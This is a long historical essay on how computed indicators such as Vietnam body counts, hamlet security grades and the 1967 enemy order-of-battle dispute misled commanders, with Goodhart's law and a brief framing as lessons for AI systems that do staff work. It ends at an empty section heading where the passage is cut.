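# Commanders Misled by Computed Indicators, from Vietnam to Kabul, and the Lessons for AI Staff Systems

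## From events in the field to a figure on a commander's desk

A military commander sees very little of a war himself. He learns about the rest from reports, and when there are too many to read, his staff turns them into figures. An indicator is a quantity that people report because they think it tracks something the commander cannot observe directly, such as the enemy's remaining strength or the safety of a rural district. Between the 1960s and 2021, American, Soviet and NATO leaders judged wars and threats of war through indicators such as counts of enemy dead, security grades for hamlets, counts of trucks and missile launchers destroyed from the air, a computer model of the balance between two superpowers, and readiness ratings for allied armies. Some of these figures were badly wrong, and others were roughly right but measured something that mattered less than their users supposed. This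 history is relevant to AI systems that do staff work, such as summarizing reports, estimating the situation and drafting plans, because they also come between events in the field and the person who decides.

### One district, ten villages

An indicator comes into use in six steps. Somebody chooses what to measure, collects reports, computes a figure, presents it, and makes a decision based on it. The decision then changes later reports. The example here is an invented district with ten villages and 20,000 inhabitants, where insurgents are active. A general in the capital wants to know how much of the district the government controls.

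Nobody can measure control directly, so the general's staff picks a proxy, something they can measure in its place. They choose attacks, and count a village as secure if it went a month without one. The choice is reasonable because attacks are visible and somebody usually reports them, but a village may be quiet either because the government protects it or because insurgents already run it and have nobody left to attack. Real staffs have also tended to choose what they could count. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, finds that the statistics Americans could most easily get right measured effort, such as fortified hamlets built and goods delivered, but not changes in the relative strength of the government and the insurgents.

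One adviser collects the reports. He reaches four villages in the month and takes the district chief's word for the other six. His form shows attacks in three villages and quiet in seven. Errors can enter at this stage without anybody lying. Late in 1967 the American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), discovered that it had understated combat deaths among South Vietnamese forces for almost two years, because its reports covered only men who died promptly after being hit. Adding those who died later of their wounds raised the 1966 total from 9,469 to 11,953. According to *The War in Numbers*, the low figures had meanwhile encouraged American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share of the fighting.

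The way a score is computed can change it even when nothing in the district has changed. Suppose seven of a district's ten villages are quiet, and those seven hold 16,000 of its 20,000 inhabitants. A clerk who counts villages gets a score of 70, while a clerk who weights by population gets 80. Neither has made a mistake, and the ten-point difference comes entirely from the choice of method.

At headquarters the district becomes one patch on a wall map, green above 75 and amber below. The staff uses the population formula, so the patch is green. The adviser's remark that he saw only four villages stays in a filing cabinet. Sometimes a caveat does reach headquarters. MACV's *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1967) includes a chart with categories for government, contested and Viet Cong, and a note explains that the 1965 and 1966 figures come from the South Vietnamese government's system and the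 1967 figures from a newer one. A reader who skips the note won't know that part of the apparent trend may come from the change of system.

The general has to decide where to put his infantry. He sees that the district is marked green, so he moves a company from there to a worse one, and he tells the district chief that he expects a score of 90 by the end of the year.

Both decisions alter the reports. The company's patrols, which had been the source of many attack reports, are gone. The district chief, whose job now depends on the score, stops forwarding small incidents. By autumn nine villages in ten are "quiet", and the general concludes that moving the company did no harm. Something similar happened off the Vietnamese coast in 1964, when American advisers began to judge the South Vietnamese patrol forces by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. According to *The War in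 Numbers*, a Vietnamese navy officer who commanded those forces recalled that the pressure for more searches drew patrols towards dense clusters of fishing boats and away from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents.

### Reliability, validity and Goodhart's law

Suppose that soldiers later capture the insurgents' tax ledger, which shows that three of the seven quiet villages had been paying taxes to the insurgents from the start. Three more villages were under attack, so four were firmly under government control. That gives a score of 40 on the general's original scale of 100, compared with the first clerk's 70. The ledger provides ground truth, which is the real state of affairs as established by a source independent of the indicator. Another letter from the district chief, however detailed, would not have provided it.

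A measure is reliable if different observers or repeated measurements agree, and valid if it matches the truth. If a second adviser had toured the ten villages that first month and also found seven quiet, the measure would have been perfectly reliable and still 30 points off. The Army hired Pool, Fowler and colleagues to examine the system of hamlet grades. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), they said at the outset that they would test only reliability, by comparing what advisers saw with what other observers saw. Testing validity required "some absolute criterion of truth", and they had none for pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control. A general who hears that his figures are "reliable" could easily take the word to mean "true".

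What happened to the score after the general demanded 90 has a name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The familiar wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from a 1997 article on auditing British universities, which the glossary entry FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers several different failures. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four of them, and the invented district can show each:

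- Regressional: the general compares fifty districts and holds up the five best scores as models. He picks some safe districts and some whose errors happened to run upwards.
- Extremal: in the middle of the range the score may follow control fairly well, while a perfect 100 could come from a district so completely lost that nobody fights there.
- Causal: withdrawing patrols that insurgents like to ambush lowers the number of attacks and does nothing for control.
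- Adversarial: the district chief hides incidents, or the insurgents themselves hold their fire for a month.

The damage a target does also depends on how wrong the measure can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models this mathematically, using a metric, an intended goal and the discrepancy between them. Earlier work had assumed that the goal and the discrepancy were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as very large values of both are extremely rare ("light-tailed"). For cases where large discrepancies are more common ("heavy-tailed"), they construct an example of overoptimisation, in which pressure on the metric continues past the point of helping the goal. The analogy with armies is loose, but if the result carries over, an open-ended tally of enemy dead or wrecked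 trucks is a more dangerous target than a capped score like the district chief's, which he can overstate by at most 60 points.

Large organizations still need proxies. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues that any competitive system with an abstract goal has to rely on them, and that competitors will then aim at the proxy and corrupt it. It adds that the corruption stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main tool for judging the system, which matters a great deal for armies. In the district, only the ledger exposed the problem, which the score could not have revealed.

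### Why the Pentagon wanted numbers

In the Second World War a commander could follow progress on a map, since taking territory and killing enemy soldiers led to victory. South Vietnam had no front line, so progress was harder to judge. HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of a book by the historian and Army colonel Gregory Daddis, gives the example of an enemy who stopped fighting, either because he had lost too many men or because he was waiting for a better moment.

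Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had done statistical work for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and then helped to run Ford. At the Pentagon he promoted systems analysis, which compares the costs and expected results of alternatives, in numbers wherever possible. The research institute RAND had helped to develop the approach and was teaching it to senior officers in short courses before McNamara took office. The best-known product of systems analysis under him was a planning and budgeting system, which RAND's *How Much Is Enough?* describes as a way to evaluate military needs and choose among ways of meeting them. The method had more to offer in deciding what to buy than in judging whether a guerrilla war was going well.

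The evidence does not really support blaming McNamara for everything numerical about Vietnam. He loved statistical briefings and could remember an astonishing number of the figures. But *The War in Numbers* suggests that the military would probably not have been much less statistical without him, and notes that its briefings stayed that way long after he left. Crane (2012), reviewing Daddis's *No Sure Victory*, also points to pressures inside the Army, where the strategy was to wear the enemy down and commanders on short tours wanted results to show before they went home. Staff officers, also on short assignments, had no incentive to improve the system or to cut the 14,000 pounds of reports it produced each day.

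McNamara's own analysts had little say in the war. Alain Enthoven, who ran the systems analysis office, and his co-author K. Wayne Smith wrote that the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed its informal studies. According to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, they also reported that the office had produced pilot studies debunking the body count. They were defending their own office, so their account deserves some skepticism.

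There was also a respectable case for using numbers instead of the narrative reports that advisers in the provinces typed until 1967. Some intelligence reports ran to hundreds of pages, and Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, finds that commanders did not widely read the advisers' accounts. Those accounts also contradicted one another. A 1962 State Department memo described "great disparities" between observers and expressed a wish for a way to make their observations regular. The disparities probably arose because each observer had seen a different part of the country. Standard forms promised regular observations, and some protection against the prejudices of Americans who thought little of the Vietnamese.

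### What "computerized" meant

According to the National Archives' *Information About Records Relating to the [Vietnam War] Operations Analysis (OPSANAL) System*, Vietnam was the first war in which computers analysed military operations on a large scale for the people directing them. Units in the field sent brief narrative reports and longer weekly summaries to MACV, and staff turned these into database records of who attacked whom, where, when and with what result. One of the resulting files has 14,017 records for 1963 and 42,910 for 1965. Analysts could combine files and have a plotter draw the result on a map.

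The Hamlet Evaluation System began grading the security and development of hamlets in January 1967. An adviser filled in a worksheet for each hamlet, and the worksheets went up through the province to Saigon. There, each hamlet's data for the month had to fit on a single punched card, a piece of stiff paper with 80 columns in which holes stood for letters and digits. Belcher gives 11,355 hamlets, so a Univac 1005 had to read 11,355 cards a month. Operators mislaid cards, and the machine frequently broke down. Magnetic tape reached Saigon in 1968, and an IBM/360 mainframe replaced the Univac in 1969, when the system was revised. Printed tables then went back down to the provinces. Bill Warnock, a district adviser in 1972, described them in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6* (2019) as large folded sheets with holes along the edges.

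A month's cards could hold at most about 900,000 characters, less than a megabyte. Young (2017), in *Computing War Narratives*, quotes an estimate by the analyst Ben Connable that the system produced some 90,000 pages of data and reports every month. The two figures may not belong to the same year, since later versions of the form had more questions, but most of those pages must still have been rearrangements of the same data. The computer sorted, averaged and tabulated what a few hundred advisers had written down, and could not check it against conditions in the villages. Robert Komer, the official in charge of pacification, told the press in 1967 that his staff could put detailed questions to the computer and "get answers of any kind", but those answers were limited to what the advisers' worksheets contained.

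### Three meanings of "misled"

To say that numbers misled a commander can mean three quite different things.

Every day an office at MACV reported how many Americans had died the day before, but it counted only the men whose death reports had already reached it. The daily number was therefore often far too low, although the weekly and monthly totals were accurate. President Lyndon Johnson received the daily number, and *The War in Numbers* judges that he probably did not understand that it was incomplete. He may therefore have believed a false figure. A footnote, or one sceptical question to the office, would have corrected the misunderstanding.

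The figure may have been accurate but irrelevant. The invented district's first score of 70 was a correct count of quiet villages, and the coastal patrols may well have searched every boat they claimed. Auditors would have passed both figures. Fixing this problem requires a different proxy. Counting the same thing more carefully makes it worse, because everyone becomes more confident in an irrelevant figure.

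A commander may also doubt a figure and use it anyway. Washington took its numbers for South Vietnamese troop strength from Saigon's official rosters, which listed 643,000 men at the end of 1967. Unit commanders padded those rosters with "ghost" soldiers and kept their pay. General William Westmoreland, who led MACV from 1964, thought the padding might come to 10 percent, and the American adviser John Paul Vann said 20. By those estimates, roughly 64,000 or 129,000 of the listed men were not serving. If Westmoreland already held this view while in command, nobody had deceived him, and he must have used the figure because an official number was useful or because he had no better one.

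Telling these situations apart requires evidence of whether the figure was accurate and a record of what the leader thought of it at the time. Public statements of confidence are weak evidence of belief. Memoirs are not much better, because a leader who lost a war has a strong motive to remember having had doubts.

On October 22, 1963, the State Department's intelligence bureau circulated a study that used the kinds of statistics McNamara trusted to argue that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and insisted that the department keep out of military analysis. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave way. According to the National Archives account, this left the Pentagon in overwhelming control of such studies and denied top officials appraisals that might have challenged its position. By December McNamara was admitting that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing his subordinates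 for statistics that showed progress. General Paul Harkins, MACV's commander, kept pressing for them until he left the following June.

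## Body counts and the crossover point in Vietnam

The United States government never let its army invade North Vietnam, or Laos on any large scale. It hoped to win by wearing down enemy forces in the South faster than they could be replaced. In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, McNamara and Rusk made this one of Westmoreland's goals for the year, according to the dissertation behind Daddis's *No Sure Victory*. Officials used the term "crossover point" for the moment when enemy losses would overtake replacements. After that, the enemy's army would shrink, and if it shrank far enough, enemy leaders might give up because they saw that they could not win.

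### The attrition equation

The idea comes down to a sum that a staff officer could do every month:

change in enemy strength = (recruits + infiltrators) − (killed + disabled + captured + deserted)

The enemy replaced its losses with recruits, who joined the insurgents inside South Vietnam, and infiltrators, who were soldiers arriving from the North. It would pass the crossover point when its losses exceeded these replacements.

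In *The Vietnam Situation*, dated May 23, 1967, the CIA (1967) estimated that the enemy could add around 13,800 men a month, up to 7,000 through recruitment and at most about 6,800 through infiltration. The agency thought that enemy losses might be approaching that number but were probably not above it.

It gave losses only as a total, so the breakdown here uses invented monthly figures of 8,000 bodies counted and 3,300 men captured or deserted. To estimate the disabled, MACV assumed that for every hundred known dead, another 28 men would die of wounds after leaving the battlefield or never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35.

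Infiltration estimates were just as uncertain. The CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967) lists 4,000 arrivals for March 1967 that analysts accepted as confirmed or probable, and 4,600 more that they considered possible. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recruits | Infiltrators | Losses | Monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
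| 35 disabled for every 100 counted dead | 7,000 | 6,800 | 14,100 | −300 |
| 28 disabled instead of 35 | 7,000 | 6,800 | 13,540 | +260 |
| 35 disabled, but one counted body in ten is false | 7,000 | 6,800 | 13,020 | +780 |
| 35 disabled, accepted infiltrators for March 1967 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 14,100 | −3,100 |
| 35 disabled, possible infiltrators included | 7,000 | 8,600 | 14,100 | +1,500 |

The sign changes so easily because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 5 percent in either number is about 700 men, more than the result in either of the first two rows. Raising the allowance for wounded men from 28 to 35 is enough to put the enemy past the crossover point, with no change on the battlefield.

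None of the terms was known to within 5 percent. MACV had estimated recruitment from the share of the male population that the insurgents could reach and from a limited number of documents, none of which gave numbers for the Mekong Delta, long the enemy's main source of manpower. The CIA did not know whether enemy recruitment was reaching or exceeding 7,000 a month, and it called estimates of enemy losses as tenuous as those of replacements. A national intelligence estimate of the previous year, *NIE 14.3-66*, had put possible recruitment at 7,000 to 10,000. Time's *The War*, a news report from the same phase of the fighting, gave only 3,000 to 5,500 recruits, with 6,000 to 7,000 infiltrators and losses as high as 15,000. At that loss rate, the enemy was losing 2,500 to 6,000 more men a month than he gained, and the magazine suggested that he might have reached the crossover point.

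Delays in detecting infiltration also made recent months look better than they were. Units reported enemy dead soon after a fight, but months could pass before a prisoner or a captured document revealed that a new regiment had arrived. The CIA's table, with data up to September 30, 1967, shows 3,600 infiltrators for June, 400 for July, 1,800 for August and none for September. According to a note, the figures for roughly the last six months are incomplete and cannot show a trend, but a reader who missed it could have concluded that Hanoi had almost stopped sending men.

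Even if enemy strength was in fact falling, that alone would have meant little. In May 1967, MACV officially estimated enemy strength at 292,000 personnel, and the CIA thought the real number might be near half a million. At a net loss of 300 a month, a force of 292,000 would have lasted about 80 years.

### How a count travelled from the platoon to Saigon

Platoon leaders often had no body count to report after a fight, because the enemy carried off many of its dead and the Americans could seldom inspect the places they had bombed or shelled. Headquarters wanted a number anyway. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled radio calls in which he said he did not know the body count and the caller told him to make one up. He would eventually offer a figure such as 250 to end the conversation. Other officers,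 according to *The War in Numbers*, counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy soldiers. Two units could also report the same bodies.

The battalion or brigade commander who passed on the body count usually held his command for six or twelve months. His superiors' evaluation decided whether he would be promoted again, and a low count hurt his chances. In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (2017), Askonas points out that building roads or winning support for the Saigon government took longer than a year. The body count was the one result an officer could reliably raise before he went home, either by looking for the enemy more often or by inflating what he found. The pressure could be open. In an anecdote in *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), a colonel discussing the body count remarked that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and a general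 replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find.

Westmoreland required a written report after every significant operation, which should have let his staff check the numbers. In May 1967 the Pentagon's systems analysts tried to use these reports in a review of 77 American operations from 1966, which their colleague Thomas Thayer later included in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (1975). The reports claimed 9,458 enemy soldiers killed or captured, but the analysts could tell from the narratives how this had happened for only 3,600 of them. Vague narratives don't prove that the counts were false, but they left an officer in Saigon who suspected a false count with little to check it against. MACV then added its allowance for wounded men to the count, so every 100 invented casualties were recorded as 128, and later as 135.

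Practice differed between units. In *Myth Body Counts Were Falsified*, a tank crewman who disputes the claim of falsification remembers that a senior officer had to verify the dead in every unit he served with, and that his crew sometimes hauled bodies out on the back of their tank for an officer to see. HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care. Both accounts are consistent with Schwarzkopf's, since commanders set the tone in their own units, but they mean that nobody could correct the national total by taking a fixed percentage off every report.

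### Operation Speedy Express

In 1968 and 1969 the Army's 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, and it recovered 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead it claimed.

Captured weapons were a useful check on body counts because soldiers had to hand them over. *The War in Numbers* rates weapons figures as much more reliable than casualty figures, and in the early 1960s American officials treated the ratio of weapons captured by the two sides as one of their most important measures. Weapons could be missing for innocent reasons. Guerrillas retrieved rifles when they could, and a gunship crew who killed a man in a flooded field could not always land to search for his. But it is hard to explain more than 10,000 missing weapons this way.

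American advisers in the delta had another explanation, charging that the division had driven up its count by killing civilians with helicopter gunships and artillery. According to Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010), General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, learned of these reports in 1969, and Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor discussed reports of widespread civilian killings with him in 1970. When the Newsweek reporter Kevin Buckley later brought him the results of the magazine's investigation, Abrams claimed to have no information. The essay is polemical, but its account of the advisers' allegations fits the weapons figure. The figures cannot show how many of the 10,899 were civilians.

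Officials in charge of pacification were furious because they believed the operation had undone years of work in the villages. Abrams promoted Ewell to a higher command, and other officers could infer that the body count mattered more than the damage to pacification.

### What the generals said in 1974

Douglas Kinnard had been an operations analyst at MACV and later commanded artillery in Vietnam. After retiring as a brigadier general, he became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*.

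About 64 percent, or some 111 men, replied, according to *Post-War Truth Telling* by Frank Jones of the Army War College. (World of Books, a bookseller, gives 67 percent, which would add about five men.) Sixty-one percent chose "often inflated" to describe the body count, and 55 percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each dead soldier on the American side, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

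According to some accounts, the same 61 percent called the body count "grossly exaggerated". Jones cites the page of the book on which "often inflated" appears. The stronger phrase comes from Kinnard himself, who used it when he described the survey to the Washington Post, according to his obituary. "Often inflated" is therefore the better wording for the generals' survey answers, although some went much further in their written comments. One called the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour, and another called the count "a fake".

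The survey is good evidence of what senior officers thought once their careers were no longer at stake, but weaker evidence of how much the counts were inflated. "Often inflated" could mean an excess of 10 percent or 100 percent, most generals had not counted bodies themselves, and by 1974 they had reason to distance themselves from a failing war. Still, they had received the reports and passed them up the chain of command, and a majority of those who replied did not trust them.

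### Was the total wrong?

Askonas argues that the Americans' serious mistake was to vastly underestimate how many losses Hanoi would accept and how far it could control those losses by declining to fight. He rejects the two standard criticisms of the body count, that officers falsified it and that it measured the wrong thing, as explanations of what went wrong at headquarters. He judges that MACV's figures for enemy dead were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, and he writes that MACV collected more than 180 metrics and that Westmoreland knew the body count had limits. He accepts that it did great damage in the field, where it became a target.

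He takes most of his facts from Daddis, who has also argued that Westmoreland's strategy was broader than attrition. In *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* (2024), Daddis finds that Westmoreland used "attrition" partly to mean a long war, and that he told an audience in April 1967 that he saw no end in sight. This is evidence against the caricature of a general who looked only at body counts, but it does little to defend the crossover calculation, which was still among Westmoreland's formal goals.

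*The War in Numbers* reaches a similar conclusion about the totals by a different route. It accepts that exaggeration was common and sometimes wild. But Americans or South Vietnamese could have seen the bodies of fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died. Many died in bombing, from disease, or in fights after which their comrades carried the bodies away. These uncounted deaths at least roughly offset the invented ones. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died in combat between 1965 and 1972, and the Vietnamese government later reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war.

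Those two figures are compatible, but they cannot confirm an error as small as 15 or 20 percent. Hanoi's numbers cover more years and more causes of death, and they are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand. Askonas also suggests that the largest share of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessment was more careful. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that troops could rarely inspect the targets. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes an officer who discovered on his second day in Vietnam that a lieutenant was choosing "intelligence targets" by picking random points on a map, so nobody firing at them could have known whom the shells had killed.

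A total that is right only because two large errors happen to cancel is also a poor guide to any particular month or province. False reports rose with pressure from above, and uncounted deaths rose with the weight of bombing, so there was no reason for the two to move together. The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, acknowledges that the military had long overstated enemy losses but considers the bias consistent enough for the upward trend to be real. That may well be true of 1966, when the fighting expanded greatly. But a crossover point is much harder to establish than a trend, because a constant bias distorts the comparison between losses and replacements even though it doesn't change the trend's direction.

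Askonas's own margin of error, 15 to 20 percent, is too large for the crossover equation to be useful, even if it might be acceptable in a history. If monthly losses were about 14,000, that margin is 2,100 to 2,800 men, and MACV was looking for a difference of a few hundred either way.

### Who started the fights

Askonas's claim about control is better supported. In the equation, American operations produce enemy losses, so more battalions and more searching should mean more enemy dead. The Pentagon's analysts examined whether this was true in their May 1967 paper, *The Strategy of Attrition*.

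They first took 56 firefights from 1966 that the writers S.L.A. Marshall and F.J. West had described in detail, and sorted them by how they began. In 37 (66 percent), the enemy attacked or ambushed Americans who were landing by helicopter, holding a position or on the move. In another seven, a hidden, fortified enemy surprised advancing Americans. American units ambushed a moving enemy in only five.

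The analysts then went back to the after-action reports and set aside losses from air strikes, artillery and mines, which left 3,215 enemy casualties they could classify. Of these, 62 percent occurred where the enemy had sought contact. A separate study by the Army itself, covering battles in late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy had started 88 percent of the fights. Neither the firefights nor the reports were random samples, and the percentages differ a good deal, but all three sets of evidence suggest that the enemy usually initiated the fighting.

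In September 1968 the analysts ran a statistical test on 30 months of data. If the Americans controlled the pace of the war, enemy deaths should have risen and fallen with American and allied operations. The analysts found that enemy deaths had almost no relationship with the number of large operations and a moderate one with the number of days battalions spent in the field. Enemy deaths had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of enemy attacks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For American deaths the correlation was 0.93. The pattern did not hold in the II Corps zone, which included the Central Highlands.

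The Army Staff objected, with some justice, that the two measures of activity were not comparable, because an operation counted once whether it led to one clash or a dozen, while every enemy attack counted separately. The Army also denied that a side had the initiative if it used its freedom mainly to avoid battle. The analysts answered that this might be true in a war like Korea, but that in a long guerrilla war, an enemy who could keep his losses low enough to outlast the Americans was doing what he needed to do.

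The correlation is the weakest part of the analysts' case, since a month of heavy fighting will have many attacks and many deaths whoever is in control. It also relies on the body count for enemy deaths. But the reporting system was biased against the analysts' conclusion, because it recorded every action inside the area of a large allied operation as started by the allies, no matter who had fired first. MACV also said much the same as the analysts in a late July 1968 briefing, reporting that the enemy had been deliberately reducing his casualties in recent months by withdrawing from unprofitable battles and relying more on bombardment.

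Even with a perfect body count, American forces could not push the enemy past the crossover point if he could choose his rate of loss. When losses approached replacements, he could attack less until they fell. He could also adjust replacements. *NIE 14.3-66* had anticipated that if losses outran recruitment in the South, Hanoi might scale down its plans for expansion or send more men. In September 1968 the analysts estimated that at the loss rates of that year's first half, which included the Tet Offensive, the enemy had enough manpower to continue for at least three more years.

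### What McNamara believed

The analysts worked for McNamara, who had doubts independently of their paper. At a White House meeting on December 18, 1965, Johnson asked him whether victory was uncertain no matter what they did militarily. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic."

In a draft memorandum for Johnson dated October 14, 1966, *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, McNamara (1966) wrote that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon" and that the enemy had adopted a strategy of keeping the Americans busy and waiting them out. According to the text in *Key Texts from Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, he also thought that the enemy could more than replace its losses through infiltration and recruitment. He therefore believed that the United States had not reached the crossover point, seven months before the CIA published its figures.

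This is better evidence than a memoir because he wrote it at the time, in secret, for the reader he most needed to persuade. He did believe that the United States had stopped losing, and so did Robert Komer, then on the White House staff. Komer went further in a forecast for 1967 and 1968, suspecting that American and allied forces might already be removing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, though the *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* describes him as sounding neither fully convinced nor conclusive. Within a few months of each other, two well-informed officials had looked at much the same indicators and disagreed about whether enemy losses exceeded replacements.

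*McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* recounts that during 1967 McNamara began to question the administration's strategy openly and, bypassing the State Department, effectively ran a peace overture himself. He had stopped believing that attrition would end the war soon, so the crossover point had not misled him. Yet he remained in charge of the department fighting the war, and the number of American troops in South Vietnam rose from 385,300 at the end of 1966 to 485,600 a year later. The public learned of his October memorandum in 1971, when the Pentagon Papers leaked.

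## Counting the enemy before the Tet offensive

Comparing an army's losses with its replacements shows whether it is shrinking, but how long it can last also depends on its size. MACV took its figure for the enemy's size from the order of battle, a list of enemy units and their estimated strength. In 1967 the total was just under 300,000, and MACV gave it to the press increasingly often. Travis (1990), in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, finds that the order of battle and the hamlet grades were the two reports officials used most to measure progress.

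A large increase in the estimate of enemy strength would have hurt any claim of progress. The same monthly losses would have been a smaller share of the enemy's army, and newspaper readers would probably have thought the army had grown. A reviewer for the CIA recalls that the reported desertions and body counts made analysts wonder how long the other side could keep fighting. If the enemy was two or three times as numerous, the desertions looked manageable.

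### What went into the total

MACV calculated total enemy strength by adding four categories. In January 1966, according to *The War in Numbers*, it reported 79,600 regular combat troops, who were North Vietnamese soldiers and the Viet Cong's full-time units (main and local forces). It also reported 16,911 support troops, such as medics and porters; 103,573 irregulars, who were full-time village guerrillas and part-time self-defence militia; and 39,175 political cadres, the party members and officials who ran the areas the Viet Cong controlled.

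MACV had a section of analysts tracking the regular units. It did little work on the other categories but still had to report numbers for them. The figure for irregulars rose to 112,760 in May 1966 and stayed there until October 1967. The figure for political cadres did not change at all in nearly two years. According to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history by Ford, a former senior CIA analyst, the CIA analyst George Allen later wrote that the estimate for guerrillas and militia was still the guess his team had made in Saigon early in 1962.

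The method also kept the total low. Walsh (1975), in *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams*, an internal CIA paper, explains that a unit enters an order of battle only after strict proof, such as prisoners or a certain number of documents from its headquarters, so the count lags behind events. An estimate uses judgement to fill the known gaps and is usually much higher. Both are useful, but a reader who mistakes an order of battle for an estimate will think the enemy weaker than the evidence suggests.

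### Sam Adams and the higher figure

From 1966, American and allied troops overran enemy headquarters and captured many documents. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, studied them and visited Vietnam, and by December he had concluded that the enemy had 600,000 people in all. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, one of his reports turned up in a safe at CIA headquarters, labeled "Indefinite Hold".

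Others at the CIA also thought the official figures were too low, although Adams later portrayed himself as a lone voice. In January 1967 George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised that MACV's total should perhaps double. The CIA's Office of National Estimates thought that the irregulars alone might number 250,000 to 300,000. Walsh lists eight occasions between June 1966 and February 1968 on which the agency either told senior officials that the official figures were too low or used higher ones. Adams's colleagues mostly accepted that the total should rise, but they doubted that anyone could say by how much with the certainty he claimed.

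MACV's own intelligence staff was also moving toward higher estimates. By May 1967 its chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to roughly double the figure for political cadres and to raise the figure for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Those increases would have added at least 95,000 people to the old figures. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, so he blocked the change and ordered another review. McChristian soon left. Blood notes in *Intelligence Drama Three Act Tragedy* that MACV and the CIA had seemed close to agreement earlier in the year, and that the quarrel broke out after MACV intelligence changed leaders.

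### The ceiling of 300,000

In July Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen that he agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000 because this was "a command position". In August the new intelligence chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, put the limit in writing, telling his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the one the press already had. A few days earlier he had written that the figure for guerrillas "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that the enemy was declining. He may have been sincere, but he had told his analysts what result to reach before they finished their work.

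By then even the lowest figures that MACV's analysts could defend added up to well over 400,000. On August 20 Abrams and Westmoreland suggested dropping the militia from the total. Abrams said openly that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that he worried reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number.

In September Carver took a team that included Adams to Saigon to settle the figures for a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, which would present the joint view of all the intelligence agencies. He cabled Richard Helms, the CIA director, that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders". Komer, by now in charge of pacification in Saigon, insisted that the estimate give no number for the militia, because counting them would push the total past 400,000, which was politically unacceptable. Carver gave way after three days.

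Adams said that a cable from Helms had left the delegation no choice. Walsh denies that such a cable existed, and Helms told Ford in 1992 that he did not remember sending one. But Helms added that Carver already knew his view that they needed agreed figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones.

The table combines figures from Walsh with MACV's earlier holdings, which come from a CIA memorandum Carver wrote the next spring, *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968).

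| Category | MACV's earlier figures | Washington's draft, August 1967 | MACV's position, 1967 | Published estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 116,552 | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 25,753 | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 112,760, including militia | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Militia and similar groups | counted with guerrillas | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
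| Political cadres | 39,175 | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Total | 294,240 | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

MACV had accepted much of the new evidence but could still keep its total near 300,000, because the negotiators had changed which groups they counted. Between the first column and the last, political cadres roughly double and support troops rise by more than a third. Together with a small rise in regulars, these changes add 46,500 to 61,500 people. Removing the militia subtracts 22,800 to 42,800. At the lower end of the range, the new total is less than 4,000 above the old one.

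Walsh argues that the CIA did not simply accept the military's numbers, and that the agreed figures for military forces fell within the range of Washington's own draft. The figures for guerrillas and the military subtotal did, but the agreed range for support troops starts 5,000 below the draft's. The range for political cadres is stranger, because its lower end is below what either side had proposed. New evidence at the conference might explain this, but so might haggling over a total, and Adams did call the proceedings "rug bazaar bargaining".

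### How the enemy shrank on paper

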